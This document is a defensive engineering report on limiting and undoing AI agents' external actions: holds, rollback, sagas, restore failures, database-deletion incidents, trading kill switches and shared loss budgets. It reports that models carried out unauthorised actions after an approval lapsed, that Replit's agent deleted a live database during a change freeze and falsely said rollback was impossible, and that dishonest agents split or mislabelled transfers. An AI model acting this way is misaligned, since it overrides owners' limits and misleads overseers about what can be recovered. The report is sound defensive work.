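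Stronger models also need notice of changes. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the instructions allowed the agent to act only while an approval and another necessary fact both held, and one of them changed while the agent was working. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, but two smaller models still did so in 10 and 15 runs. Prompt notices are therefore worth sending, but the check at release has to work even if the agent ignores them.

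The approval and the held item often belong to different systems, which makes that last check harder. Santos-Grueiro proposes a permit that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. If someone withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the permit can still work until it expires. A company that needs to be able to stop an action at any moment would have to make its permits revocable.

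Giving the agent a permitted alternative also helps. In 12 coding runs with three strong models, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission to publish to the live system without telling it. The software blocked each attempt to publish there, and in 11 runs the agent then published to a separate test environment, as its instructions allowed.

### Steps that depend on held work

An agent can keep working during a hold because the software responds immediately. Atomix, for example, replies that an email is queued. The agent must not assume from this that the email has been sent. If it writes "customer informed" in the order record and a reviewer then cancels the email, the record will be wrong.

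One solution is to hold the later step as well. The note in the order record joins the same transaction as the email, so cancelling the email also removes the note. This works well for short chains, but a long chain can leave a lot of work depending on an action that may never happen.

The other solution is to wait for confirmation before starting the dependent step. EffectMatch does this by comparing what an action changed with what someone approved. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a person approves marking an invoice as paid, but the database automatically adds a notification that the person didn't approve. EffectMatch finds the extra change, rolls back both changes and blocks the next step. A program that checked only the command's success message would have continued.

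Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on three database tasks. In 27 runs, the command was correct but the database produced a different result. A rule that checked only the commands accepted all 27, while EffectMatch rejected them all and accepted all nine correct runs. EffectMatch requires someone to specify the right outcome in advance, which is practical for a refund of a known amount but difficult for an open-ended request to fix a slow server.

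Many outside services can't show the result before it takes effect. A payment provider, for instance, may have no draft stage. The software can check the request beforehand, but it can read the provider's records only after any mistake has happened. If the provider's reply gets lost, the dependent steps have to wait until someone finds out whether the payment went through. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which describes another transaction system for agents, notes that the outbox records only the intention to act, so the designer needs separate rules for timeouts and late replies. The paper's experiments don't cover those cases.

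### A 15-minute hold at the retail company

Suppose the retail company holds its delivery-date emails for 15 minutes, then sends them if no one objects. One morning, the agent learns that a parcel will arrive late.

| Time | What happens to the email | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An email giving Thursday as the new delivery date enters the outbox | Receives the reply "queued" and turns to a server alert |
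| 10:04 | A reviewer reads it and has no objection | Changes a server setting |
| 10:06 | The warehouse finds a faster route and changes the date to Wednesday | Handles another customer's order |
| 10:15 | The software compares the email with the order record, finds different dates and cancels it | Learns that the date has changed and writes a new email |

The date was correct when the reviewer looked at 10:04, so the reviewer made no mistake. The check at release caught an error that arose later. The new email starts its own 15-minute hold, so the customer receives it at 10:30.

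The agent makes about 150 calls in those 15 minutes. It writes six emails an hour, so only one or two of those calls are emails. If the company held every email, an average of 1.5 would be waiting at any time, and about 99% of the agent's calls would still go ahead without this delay.

The hold doesn't work for a step whose reply the agent needs straight away. For example, an agent that orders extra server capacity can't send traffic to the new server until the provider replies with its address, and an outbox can only return "queued". Since the order is compensable, the company would do better to let it go through at once and limit how much the agent may spend.

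Conversations have the same problem. Suppose a customer's account lists two addresses and the parcel leaves at 10:20. If the agent's question enters the outbox at 10:00 and is held until 10:15, the customer has five minutes to answer. The company could instead let the agent send that question immediately, using a fixed template that the agent can't add text to, and hold the change of address. In a live chat, even a one-minute hold on every message would be too long, so the company has to limit what the agent can say or have a person take part in the conversation.

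Urgent repairs can't wait either. If the checkout server has stopped working, holding the restart for 15 minutes prevents customers from buying anything for another 15 minutes. The company should instead alert an engineer and restart the server as soon as the engineer approves. While it waits, the agent can collect the logs the engineer will want to see.

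## Undoing what has already taken effect

Some mistakes get past a hold, and urgent actions such as a restart never go through one. Once a mistake has taken effect, what people can do about it depends mostly on what the company saved beforehand. It can prepare in several ways:

- A snapshot is a copy of everything in one place at one moment, such as a server's disk. It is simple to restore, but restoring it removes every later change, whether right or wrong.
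- A version history keeps each saved version of a file, so staff can compare versions and go back to one.
- An undo log stores the old value whenever the agent changes something. Staff can then reverse one change and leave the rest alone.
- A compensating action also needs preparation. The company has to know in advance what would make up for the mistake, what that costs and what details it needs, such as an order number and a cancellation deadline.

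Snapshots, version histories and undo logs only work on data that the company controls. To undo a courier booking or a payment, the company needs a compensating action.

### Sagas

Many tasks have several steps, and a failure near the end leaves the earlier steps in place. Databases normally avoid this by treating the whole task as one transaction, but that can mean locking records until the last step finishes. The computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for tasks that take too long for this. A saga splits the task into smaller transactions that take effect straight away, and pairs each with a compensating transaction. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write it as:

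S = T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

Tᵢ is a step and Cᵢ is the action that compensates for it. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ to C₁.

The order in which the software undoes steps matters because later steps often rely on earlier ones. Suppose the retail company's agent reserves a replacement kettle, books a courier to collect it and then fails to update the customer's order. The software should cancel the courier before it releases the kettle. If it released the kettle first, another customer could buy it while the courier was still on the way.

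A drawback of sagas is that other people can see the unfinished work. While the kettle is reserved, the website may show it as out of stock to a second customer, who then leaves. Cancelling the reservation corrects the stock count but doesn't bring that customer back.

SagaLLM applies this pattern to groups of agents that plan together. Chang and Geng worry that a model in a long conversation can forget what it has booked, so their software keeps the records. It logs each operation with its compensating action and keeps a graph of which operations depend on which. When a flight falls through, the software uses the graph to find the hotel and train bookings that relied on it, and leaves unrelated bookings alone. Separate agents check the plan because a model is poor at finding its own mistakes.

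Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems such as coordinating travel for a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner. They report that it kept to the constraints and adapted to disruptions much better than standalone models. This supports keeping the records outside the model, but it is weaker evidence about compensation, because a real hotel can refuse to cancel a booking.

STRATUS, a 2025 system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, has a safety rule, transactional no-regression, that a failed repair shouldn't leave the service worse than before. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, treats the rule as a form of rollback. The review also found that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study from production.

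### Going back to a single point in time

An agent often changes its own files and an outside database in the same task. If staff restore only the files, the two no longer match. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, describe a system that restores both together:

1. Between tool calls, Planarian briefly freezes the agent's sandbox and saves whatever has changed in its files and running programs. It also notes how many outside calls the agent has made so far.
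2. When the agent changes a database, software in between saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected. All of this happens in one transaction, so a change can't go through without its undo record.
3. If Planarian has no way to compensate for a request, it rejects the request.
4. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, runs the compensating actions from newest to oldest and then restores the files and programs.
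5. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, and Planarian adds a note about what it has restored. Without the note, the agent might rely on changes that no longer exist.

New tool calls have to wait while Planarian takes a snapshot. They also have to wait during a rollback, because otherwise the agent could make new changes while the software is removing the old ones.

Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's requests on 50 database tasks and replayed them with and without Planarian. Saving a restore point after every request, and rolling back, added 3% to completion time. On nine system-administration tasks the extra time was 1%, compared with 20% for a version that made full copies. Much of the copying happens while the agent waits for its model to respond. Saving a restore point after every tool call therefore seems practical, at least for an agent that spends much of its time waiting.

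Guo and colleagues also let an agent use rollback to retry parts of video games. Its score in a Mario game was 15 times as high as without Planarian, and its scores in two other games were 1.4 times as high. The agent also scored better when Planarian only took snapshots, so rollback doesn't explain the whole gain. They think the snapshots may have changed the timing of the game. None of these tests measured whether a person would notice a mistake and choose the right restore point.

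The prototype can compensate only for database commands, so it can't undo a courier booking. It also assumes that only the agent changes the data it is working on. That assumption fails for the retail company, because staff, customers and other software all write to its order database.

### When the undo destroys someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague makes a change between the agent's mistake and the undo. In their file experiment, the agent edits a text file and the software tries to undo the edit in one of three ways. It can restore the whole file from a copy, restore the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit, or do a three-way merge. The merge compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now, so the software can separate the agent's changes from the colleague's.

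| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit is lost | File stays as it is | Agent's edit goes, colleague's stays |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit is lost | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

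Each result was the same for all four versions of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where there was any. Where the table shows the file left as it is, the agent's mistake remains and a person has to fix it.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with Git. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved version of a project) worked in ordinary cases. But when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If someone then carried on, they would save an ordinary commit, and the project's history wouldn't show that the two lines had been joined. In another test, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the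 branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk.

The agent created a table in a SQLite database, and someone else added a row to the table. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed that person's row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have counted this as a success.

A conditional undo did better. The software saved a record's old value before the agent changed it, and later restored that value only if the record still held the agent's value. This worked when someone had edited a different row in the meantime. When someone had edited the same row, the undo left the newer value in place.

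These were small tests, chosen to expose particular weaknesses, so they don't indicate how often recovery fails. The changes also happened one after another, so Waghmare and Sufi didn't test a colleague saving an edit between the software's check and its undo. But the tests do show that a recovery has to remove the mistake and keep everyone else's later work.

The second check gets harder to pass the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. The retail company's agent makes 90 restorable changes an hour. If staff notice a wrong setting after three hours and restore everything from a snapshot, they also lose about 270 of the agent's other changes and any changes colleagues made in that time. An undo log lets them reverse only the wrong setting.

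Reversing a single change can also remove too little. Suppose the agent enters the wrong exchange rate and then uses it to reprice 50 products. Correcting the rate leaves 50 wrong prices. To find them, staff need a record, such as SagaLLM's dependency graph, of which later actions used the wrong rate. Without one, they have to choose between correcting only the rate and restoring a snapshot, which also erases good work.

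### Restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

Many agent tools let a user rewind the conversation to an earlier point. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that rewinding does not undo files the agent has written or requests it has sent. The rewind itself may also be incomplete, because the server that runs the model can keep intermediate results from the abandoned conversation. In an audit the paper cites, these leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case.

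A restored agent can also repeat actions. Imagine that the retail company's agent refunds a customer $40 and then crashes. The company restarts it from a checkpoint saved just before the refund. The agent has no memory of the refund, so it pays the customer again.

Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a reference number that stays the same when the software retries a request. The payment provider recognises the number and doesn't pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can fail with agents because the model rewrites the request each time, so the retry may have different wording and a different key.

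*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as timestamps and paying attention to the amount and the recipient. What happens next depends on the match:

- If the call means the same as one in the log, the software returns the recorded reply and doesn't send the call again.
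- If it differs in substance, for example because the recipient has changed, the software blocks it and shows the agent the earlier record. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch of the work.
- If it reuses a credential that was valid only once, the software warns the agent before the attempt.

Such a comparison could confuse a repeated refund with a second, legitimate refund of $40 to the same customer. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that the text of the calls isn't always enough to tell a repeated call from a new one. The record also has to link each call to the real-world action it belongs to. In their example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop and the agent authorises payment to one supplier. The agent returns to a checkpoint from before the approval to compare another supplier.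 If the software looks only at the restored files, it may ask for a second approval or pay the second supplier as well. The retail company could avoid the confusion by having its software, not the model, give each refund a number before the agent requests it.

A saga has a related weakness, because it depends on the software identifying which step failed. If a payment provider takes the money and its reply gets lost, the agent gets only a timeout. Trying again may charge the customer twice, and treating the step as failed may leave a charge that nobody refunds. The safest response is to look up the charge at the provider first. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on this kind of fault. It pairs 36 ordinary workflows with 36 faults, to separate agents that can do a task from those that can also recover from an external failure.

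Even when a restore works, it may bring back the cause of the problem. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, a snapshot from step 80 would usually contain the mistake. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the proportions may differ for an agent that looks after servers. It still seems wise to keep older snapshots and to correct the plan before restarting the agent.

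Few research systems offer a way to undo an agent's actions. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with rollback. Some of those 27 only correct the agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished task. The survey maps one research area and doesn't measure how common rollback is in products. Some of the companies in the cases below already had a working undo.

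### Three deleted databases

Coding agents have deleted several live databases, and the owners' accounts show what recovery is like in practice.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent also wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. The software blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

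Replit's checkpoints made this possible. According to its documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes and discards everything after the checkpoint. Lemkin could have found this out in minutes, but he initially believed the agent. Anyone who needs to know whether something is recoverable should check with the provider or try the restore in a copy, because an agent's answer may be a guess. Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from live ones and to improve rollback, according to SFist (2025).

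The engineer Alexey Grigorev gives a much more detailed account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). His course platform, DataTalks.Club, ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. In February 2026 he was working on a new laptop without that file, so Terraform began creating duplicates of what was already running. He asked his agent, Claude Code, to remove them. He then gave it an archive from his old computer, and the agent put the old file in place without his noticing. That file listed the real platform, so when the agent told Terraform to destroy everything on the list, Terraform deleted the live database, the network and the servers.

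Grigorev saw the agent announce the command and let it go ahead because the explanation sounded logical. He noticed the damage soon afterwards, when the site was down, but the automatic snapshots were gone too. AWS support found one that he couldn't see in his own account, and he paid for a higher level of support to speed up the recovery. The database came back 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers.

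The PocketOS deletion on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*) took longer to resolve. PocketOS's founder, Crane, believed that the backups had disappeared with the volume that held them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but still existed at the payment company, which went on billing them. Railway did have usable backups, and it also keeps separate offsite copies in case of a disaster, as Abdelwahab explains. Crane announced the recovery in a post dated 27 April, shown in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

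| | Replit, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent deleted | A live database of business contacts | The course database, network and servers | The live database for car-rental bookings |
| Where the usable copy was | In Replit's checkpoints | At AWS, invisible to the customer | At Railway, apparently deleted |
| What came back | The data | The database, including 2.5 years of coursework | First a three-month-old copy, then the lost data |
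| How long it took | Replit doesn't seem to have published a time | 24 hours | Up to three days |

All three owners got their data back, but people may be more willing to write about a deletion that ends well. Grigorev and Crane depended on a copy they couldn't reach themselves, so they recovered as much through luck as preparation. At PocketOS, the restore was quick, and most of the delay came from finding out whether a copy existed and reaching someone who could use it.

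The late recovery also led to the same problem as in the file experiment. By the time the lost data came back, PocketOS's customers had been working from the old copy and adding to it by hand. Replacing the old copy with the recovered database would have erased those additions, so somebody had to combine the two.

### A recovery drill

Grigorev now tests his backups every night. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m., and about an hour later a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The program runs a simple query to check that the database works, then switches it off and keeps it as a spare until the next night. He also keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, so the command that destroyed the platform couldn't delete them if it ran again.

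This is a good model for the automatic part of a drill. The query only counts the rows in one table, though, so it would pass even if the backup were a week old. A better check looks for a record that someone added just before the backup.

The retail company should also have people practise recovery, in a test copy of its systems. Four exercises would cover the main cases.

| What to restore | How to set it up | What counts as failure |
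|---|---|---|
| One wrong setting | The agent changes a setting, then a colleague changes another one | The colleague's change is missing, or the wrong setting is still there |
| The order database | Someone deletes the test database along with every backup the agent's credentials can reach | Staff can't restore it without the provider's help, or the last order before the backup is missing |
| An interrupted refund | The payment test service makes the refund but drops its reply, and the agent restarts from a checkpoint | The customer gets two refunds or none |
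| A half-finished replacement | The agent reserves a kettle and books a courier, then the next step fails | The courier booking survives, or a cancellation fails and nobody hears about it |

In a recovery drill, someone who didn't design the procedure should carry it out from the written instructions, without asking the agent what is recoverable. If that person needs a password that only one colleague knows, the drill has failed, because that colleague may be unavailable when a real mistake happens.

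The company should time each stage of recovery separately. In a hypothetical drill with the order database, staff take 5 minutes to stop the agent, 25 to find the right backup, 30 to restore it and 20 to check the result. The restore takes less than half of the 80-minute total. Suppose a real deletion then happens at 2 p.m. and the warehouse needs the orders by 5 p.m., a reversal window of three hours. If staff take two hours to notice the deletion, recovery finishes at 5.20 p.m., 20 minutes too late. Labelling the backups clearly, so that staff find the right one in 5 minutes instead of 25, would bring the finish to exactly 5 p.m., but the company would also need a faster alarm to have any margin.

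Staff should also measure the gap between the backup and the deletion. A backup from 2 a.m. contains none of the orders that customers placed in the 12 hours before a deletion at 2 p.m. In that time the agent alone would have produced about 1,440 external effects, including 72 emails. The customers still have those emails, and the payment provider still has the charges, but the restored database has no record of either. If staff restart the agent at that point, it may send the emails and make the charges again. Staff should keep timing the drill until they have matched the database against the payment provider's records and the log of sent emails.

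## Capping exposure with budgets and automatic cut-offs

Restoring a database does little good if the agent that deleted it is still running and about to delete another. An action budget limits how much damage agents can do before anyone notices, and an automatic cut-off stops them when they reach the limit. Electronic trading firms have long used such limits, but in several recorded cases the limits didn't stop the loss.

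### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the router began sending orders that no customer had asked for. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill just 212 customer orders, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million.

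The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the fault back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares it had already traded. Power Peg needed that count to know when to stop. Nobody retested it.
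3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg on. It kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that the customers' orders were already complete.

Knight had warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

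After the opening, Knight's technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too. The SEC didn't estimate how much this added to the loss. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The case is a good argument for stopping such a system before diagnosing it.

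At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where these trades were coming from. In terms of the timing condition, Knight lost most of its time deciding and acting, after staff had seen the first signs.

The account also had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. By the end, the router had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate, the position would have passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic cut-off at that limit might also have blocked some legitimate trading, but it would have acted about 45 minutes sooner than the staff did.

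### Trading limits and kill switches

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, and Knight's $12 million penalty was the first under it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to prevent orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set total. Knight's screen showed positions only after the trades had happened, so it couldn't prevent such orders.

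The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that if any electronic system is involved in a trade, the check beforehand must be automatic too. It doesn't prescribe a limit, but a broker must be able to show why it chose its limit, how the limit meaningfully reduces the possible loss, and how it checks that the limit is still appropriate. Asking the same questions about an agent's budget would expose one so large that the agent could never spend it.

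Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect, but it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live prices. It fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

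The European Union's rules are more detailed. As adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls at several stages:

| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before releasing an algorithm | Limit how many securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and how many markets it uses |
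| Before each order | Block unusual prices and very large orders, and limit the number of messages |
| During trading | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, and raise alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Every year | Test the controls at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

The emergency control is called a kill switch. The regulation also requires firms to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that they can use the switch selectively. They must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and plan how to manage the positions it leaves behind.

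A kill switch can cancel only actions that haven't happened yet. For the retail company's agent, it would revoke the agent's credentials and cancel every email in the outbox. But it could interrupt a task halfway, leaving a kettle reserved for a customer with no courier booked to collect it. The company should test the switch while the agent is busy, in a copy of its systems, and check what the agent leaves unfinished. To follow the European standard, it would run that test at twice the workload of the agent's busiest hour.

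Firms must also count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that did not include orders still waiting at an exchange. A fast program can send many orders before the first result comes back, so a limit that counts only completed trades takes effect too late.

### Warnings that a person can click through

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion across 349 companies. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override.

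The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority explains that a trader can override the soft blocks in the list of warnings but not the hard blocks. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of the order. Later automatic controls blocked or suspended most of the rest. The broker still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million.

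People did much worse than the automatic controls. One monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't react to 284 alerts. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts about the order. The trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order after about 15 minutes.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on an order's total value, although its New York counterpart had had one since 2013. Such a block would have stopped the whole order. The London system instead had a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, which allowed a total of $698 billion across 349 companies. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million, but the lower limit alone would still allow $87 billion, so reducing individual limits is a poor substitute for limiting the total.

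### How an irreversibility budget works

Groups of agents have the same problem when each has its own limit and nobody limits the total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of 50 purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. A supplier's prices jump, and every agent reasonably decides to buy immediately. No agent breaks its limit, but together they commit the company to far more than anyone approved.

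Their irreversibility budget is a shared running total of the losses that would remain after the company had cancelled, refunded or repaired everything it could. Ordinary software keeps the total and adds the loss from each effect before releasing that effect. These losses differ greatly between a cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract.

For an order of value *v*, the remaining loss is:

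remaining loss = v × (1 − r)

Here *r* is the share of the value that the company gets back. Since nobody knows *r* in advance, the software charges enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, the company loses 25% of an order's value on average but more than 52% in one case in 20, so the charge is 0.52 × v.

The software then decides whether there is room for the effect:

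1. An agent requests an effect. The software works out the charge, *c*, from a trusted description of the tool. The agent can't set or change the charge.
2. The software looks up three accounts: the agent's, its workflow's and the whole organisation's. Each account has a limit, *B*, and records how much agents have reserved for effects in progress and committed to completed ones.
3. If reserved + committed + c > B in any of the three accounts, the software refuses the effect.
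4. Otherwise, it adds *c* to the reserved amount in all three accounts and issues a reservation number.
5. When the effect has gone through, the software moves the charge from reserved to committed. If the agent cancels the effect, or compensation succeeds, the software gives the charge back.

The software has to carry out steps 3 and 4 as one indivisible operation. Suppose $8,000 is left and two agents each request an effect with a charge of $7,800. If the software checked both requests before recording either, it would approve both and exceed the limit by $7,600.

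A typical order in the simulation is worth about $15,000, so its charge is 0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800. The $250,000 budget has room for 32 such orders, which use $249,600, and the software would refuse the 33rd. The 32 orders are worth $480,000. At the average recovery rate the company would lose about $120,000 of that, so the loss from a full budget would normally be well below $250,000.

The company could instead divide the $250,000 equally and give each of the 50 agents $5,000. That would also cap total spending, but no agent could afford even one typical order. With a shared budget, agents that have something to buy can use money the others aren't spending.

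### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the purchasing agents over a day of 1,000 time steps. During a 50-step burst, each agent was 100 times as likely to propose an order, which works out to about 125 proposals in the burst and 24 in the rest of the day. They ran each version 300 times.

| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of the $250,000 limit |
|---|---|
| Each agent's own limits | 2.4 |
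| Cut-off after observed losses reach the limit, with a delay of 50 steps | 2.2 |
| The same cut-off with no delay | 1.03 |
| Shared budget | 0.48 |

The agents exceeded the total in all 300 runs when they had only individual limits, but in none when they shared a budget. The cut-off triggered by losses worked well only if it detected them instantly. A 50-step delay lasted as long as the burst itself, so most of the damage was done before the cut-off took effect. Knight's monitoring screen had the same weakness, although here the stop was automatic.

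With 1,000 agents, the loss under individual limits reached 48 times the total limit, while the loss under the shared budget stayed near 0.48 times that limit. The simulation increased the number of agents 20-fold but kept the total limit at $250,000, so the loss under individual limits also grew 20-fold. A real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a higher limit. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing the controls than for predicting how much a company would lose.

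A shared budget also makes it harder to avoid a limit by splitting a transaction. When a group of dishonest agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into small payments, the individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000. Adding a rule that no agent could use more than 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

Reserving and confirming a charge took only 2.6 millionths of a second on one computer, but that test kept everything in memory. A real system would be slower because it would have to save each change and coordinate between machines. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler haven't tested the budget with working agents.

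### When the price is wrong

The budget limits the charges, which are only estimates of what the company will lose. When the researchers set every charge at half its correct value, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When charges were four times too high, the agents could complete only 5% of the work they proposed, measured by value. Overcharging is the safer error because people will soon complain about agents that can't get anything done, while undercharging may go unnoticed until the losses arrive.

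Wrong labels can also let losses exceed the limit. When dishonest agents could pass off final transfers as refundable, the amount they moved rose to about $1 million, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. The software should therefore classify each effect from the tool and the exact request, then check the classification against the receipt. If it can't classify the effect, it should charge the highest price of any class that might fit. The company still depends on whoever wrote the tool's description to have described it accurately.

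The budget is also unreliable when losses rise together. Suppose the company has filled its budget with 32 orders of $15,000, expecting to recover about 75% if they are mistakes. But the orders all went to the same few suppliers, who can't take everything back, so the company recovers only 25%. It loses $360,000, while its accounts still show it within the $250,000 limit. In the simulation, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs when recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the burst.

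Raising the charges when a burst begins would solve this only if the software detected the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than no detection. A company that can foresee a common cause of bursts, such as a price alert that all its agents receive, could charge more for the resulting orders from the start.

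Common causes seem to be a realistic concern. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public tests. The external effect an agent produced depended much more on the task than on the agent. When the test's designers planted the same malicious instruction in many runs, it led to the same effect in 84% of them on average. These were separate test runs rather than agents working side by side in a company, but agents that share a model and a source of information could easily make the same mistake at the same time.

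Even a correctly priced budget blocks some useful work. The shared budget let through all routine orders before the burst but only 14% of orders during it, and some of the blocked orders may have been good purchases. Once agents had spent the budget, routine work also stopped until the next period. Doubling the budget let agents spend more, but losses then exceeded the original limit in up to a third of runs.

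Giving each workflow its own smaller budget reduces this problem. When a faulty workflow and a healthy one shared a single budget, the healthy one completed 48% of its work. When the faulty workflow was capped at 60% of the total, the healthy one completed 89%. This is a reason for the retail company not to let an agent that buys server capacity and an agent that issues refunds draw freely on the same money.

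### Simpler budgets

Not every harm has a price. The retail company could put a dollar figure on a cancellation fee, but it would struggle to price a leaked home address. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a budget for military agents that doesn't need dollar amounts. Each tool call gets a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something that nobody can undo. The software adds up the scores:

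total used = score of call 1 + score of call 2 + … + score of the latest call

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to stop and ask for permission to continue. It must also show the commander its planned calls and how much of the budget they would use. In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and a collective budget of 25. If all eight spent at the same rate, they would reach the collective limit after using just over 3 each.

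This is easier to set up than a budget in dollars, but it measures losses poorly. Sahoo's scores partly reflect how many people or systems an action affects, but no score can exceed 1, so five minor irreversible actions may use as much of the budget as five disastrous ones. The formula also adds an action's score only after the agent has acted. An agent that has used 4.9 out of 5 could still take an action that scores 1 and ask for permission only afterwards. Checking the total before each action, as the irreversibility budget does, avoids this.

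Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that adding up fixed scores suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large group. Their own budget also adds up charges, so it fails when losses rise together. But their charges measure the size of the loss and could rise in response to a common cause. For harms with no sensible price, they suggest keeping separate budgets. The retail company might have one in dollars for purchases and another that counts emails.

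Software operations teams use error budgets, which measure failures that have already happened. If a team promises that its website will work 99.9% of the time, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A team that has used up its budget typically stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service recovers. Developers and operators agree in advance when to slow down, so they don't have to argue about it after every failure.

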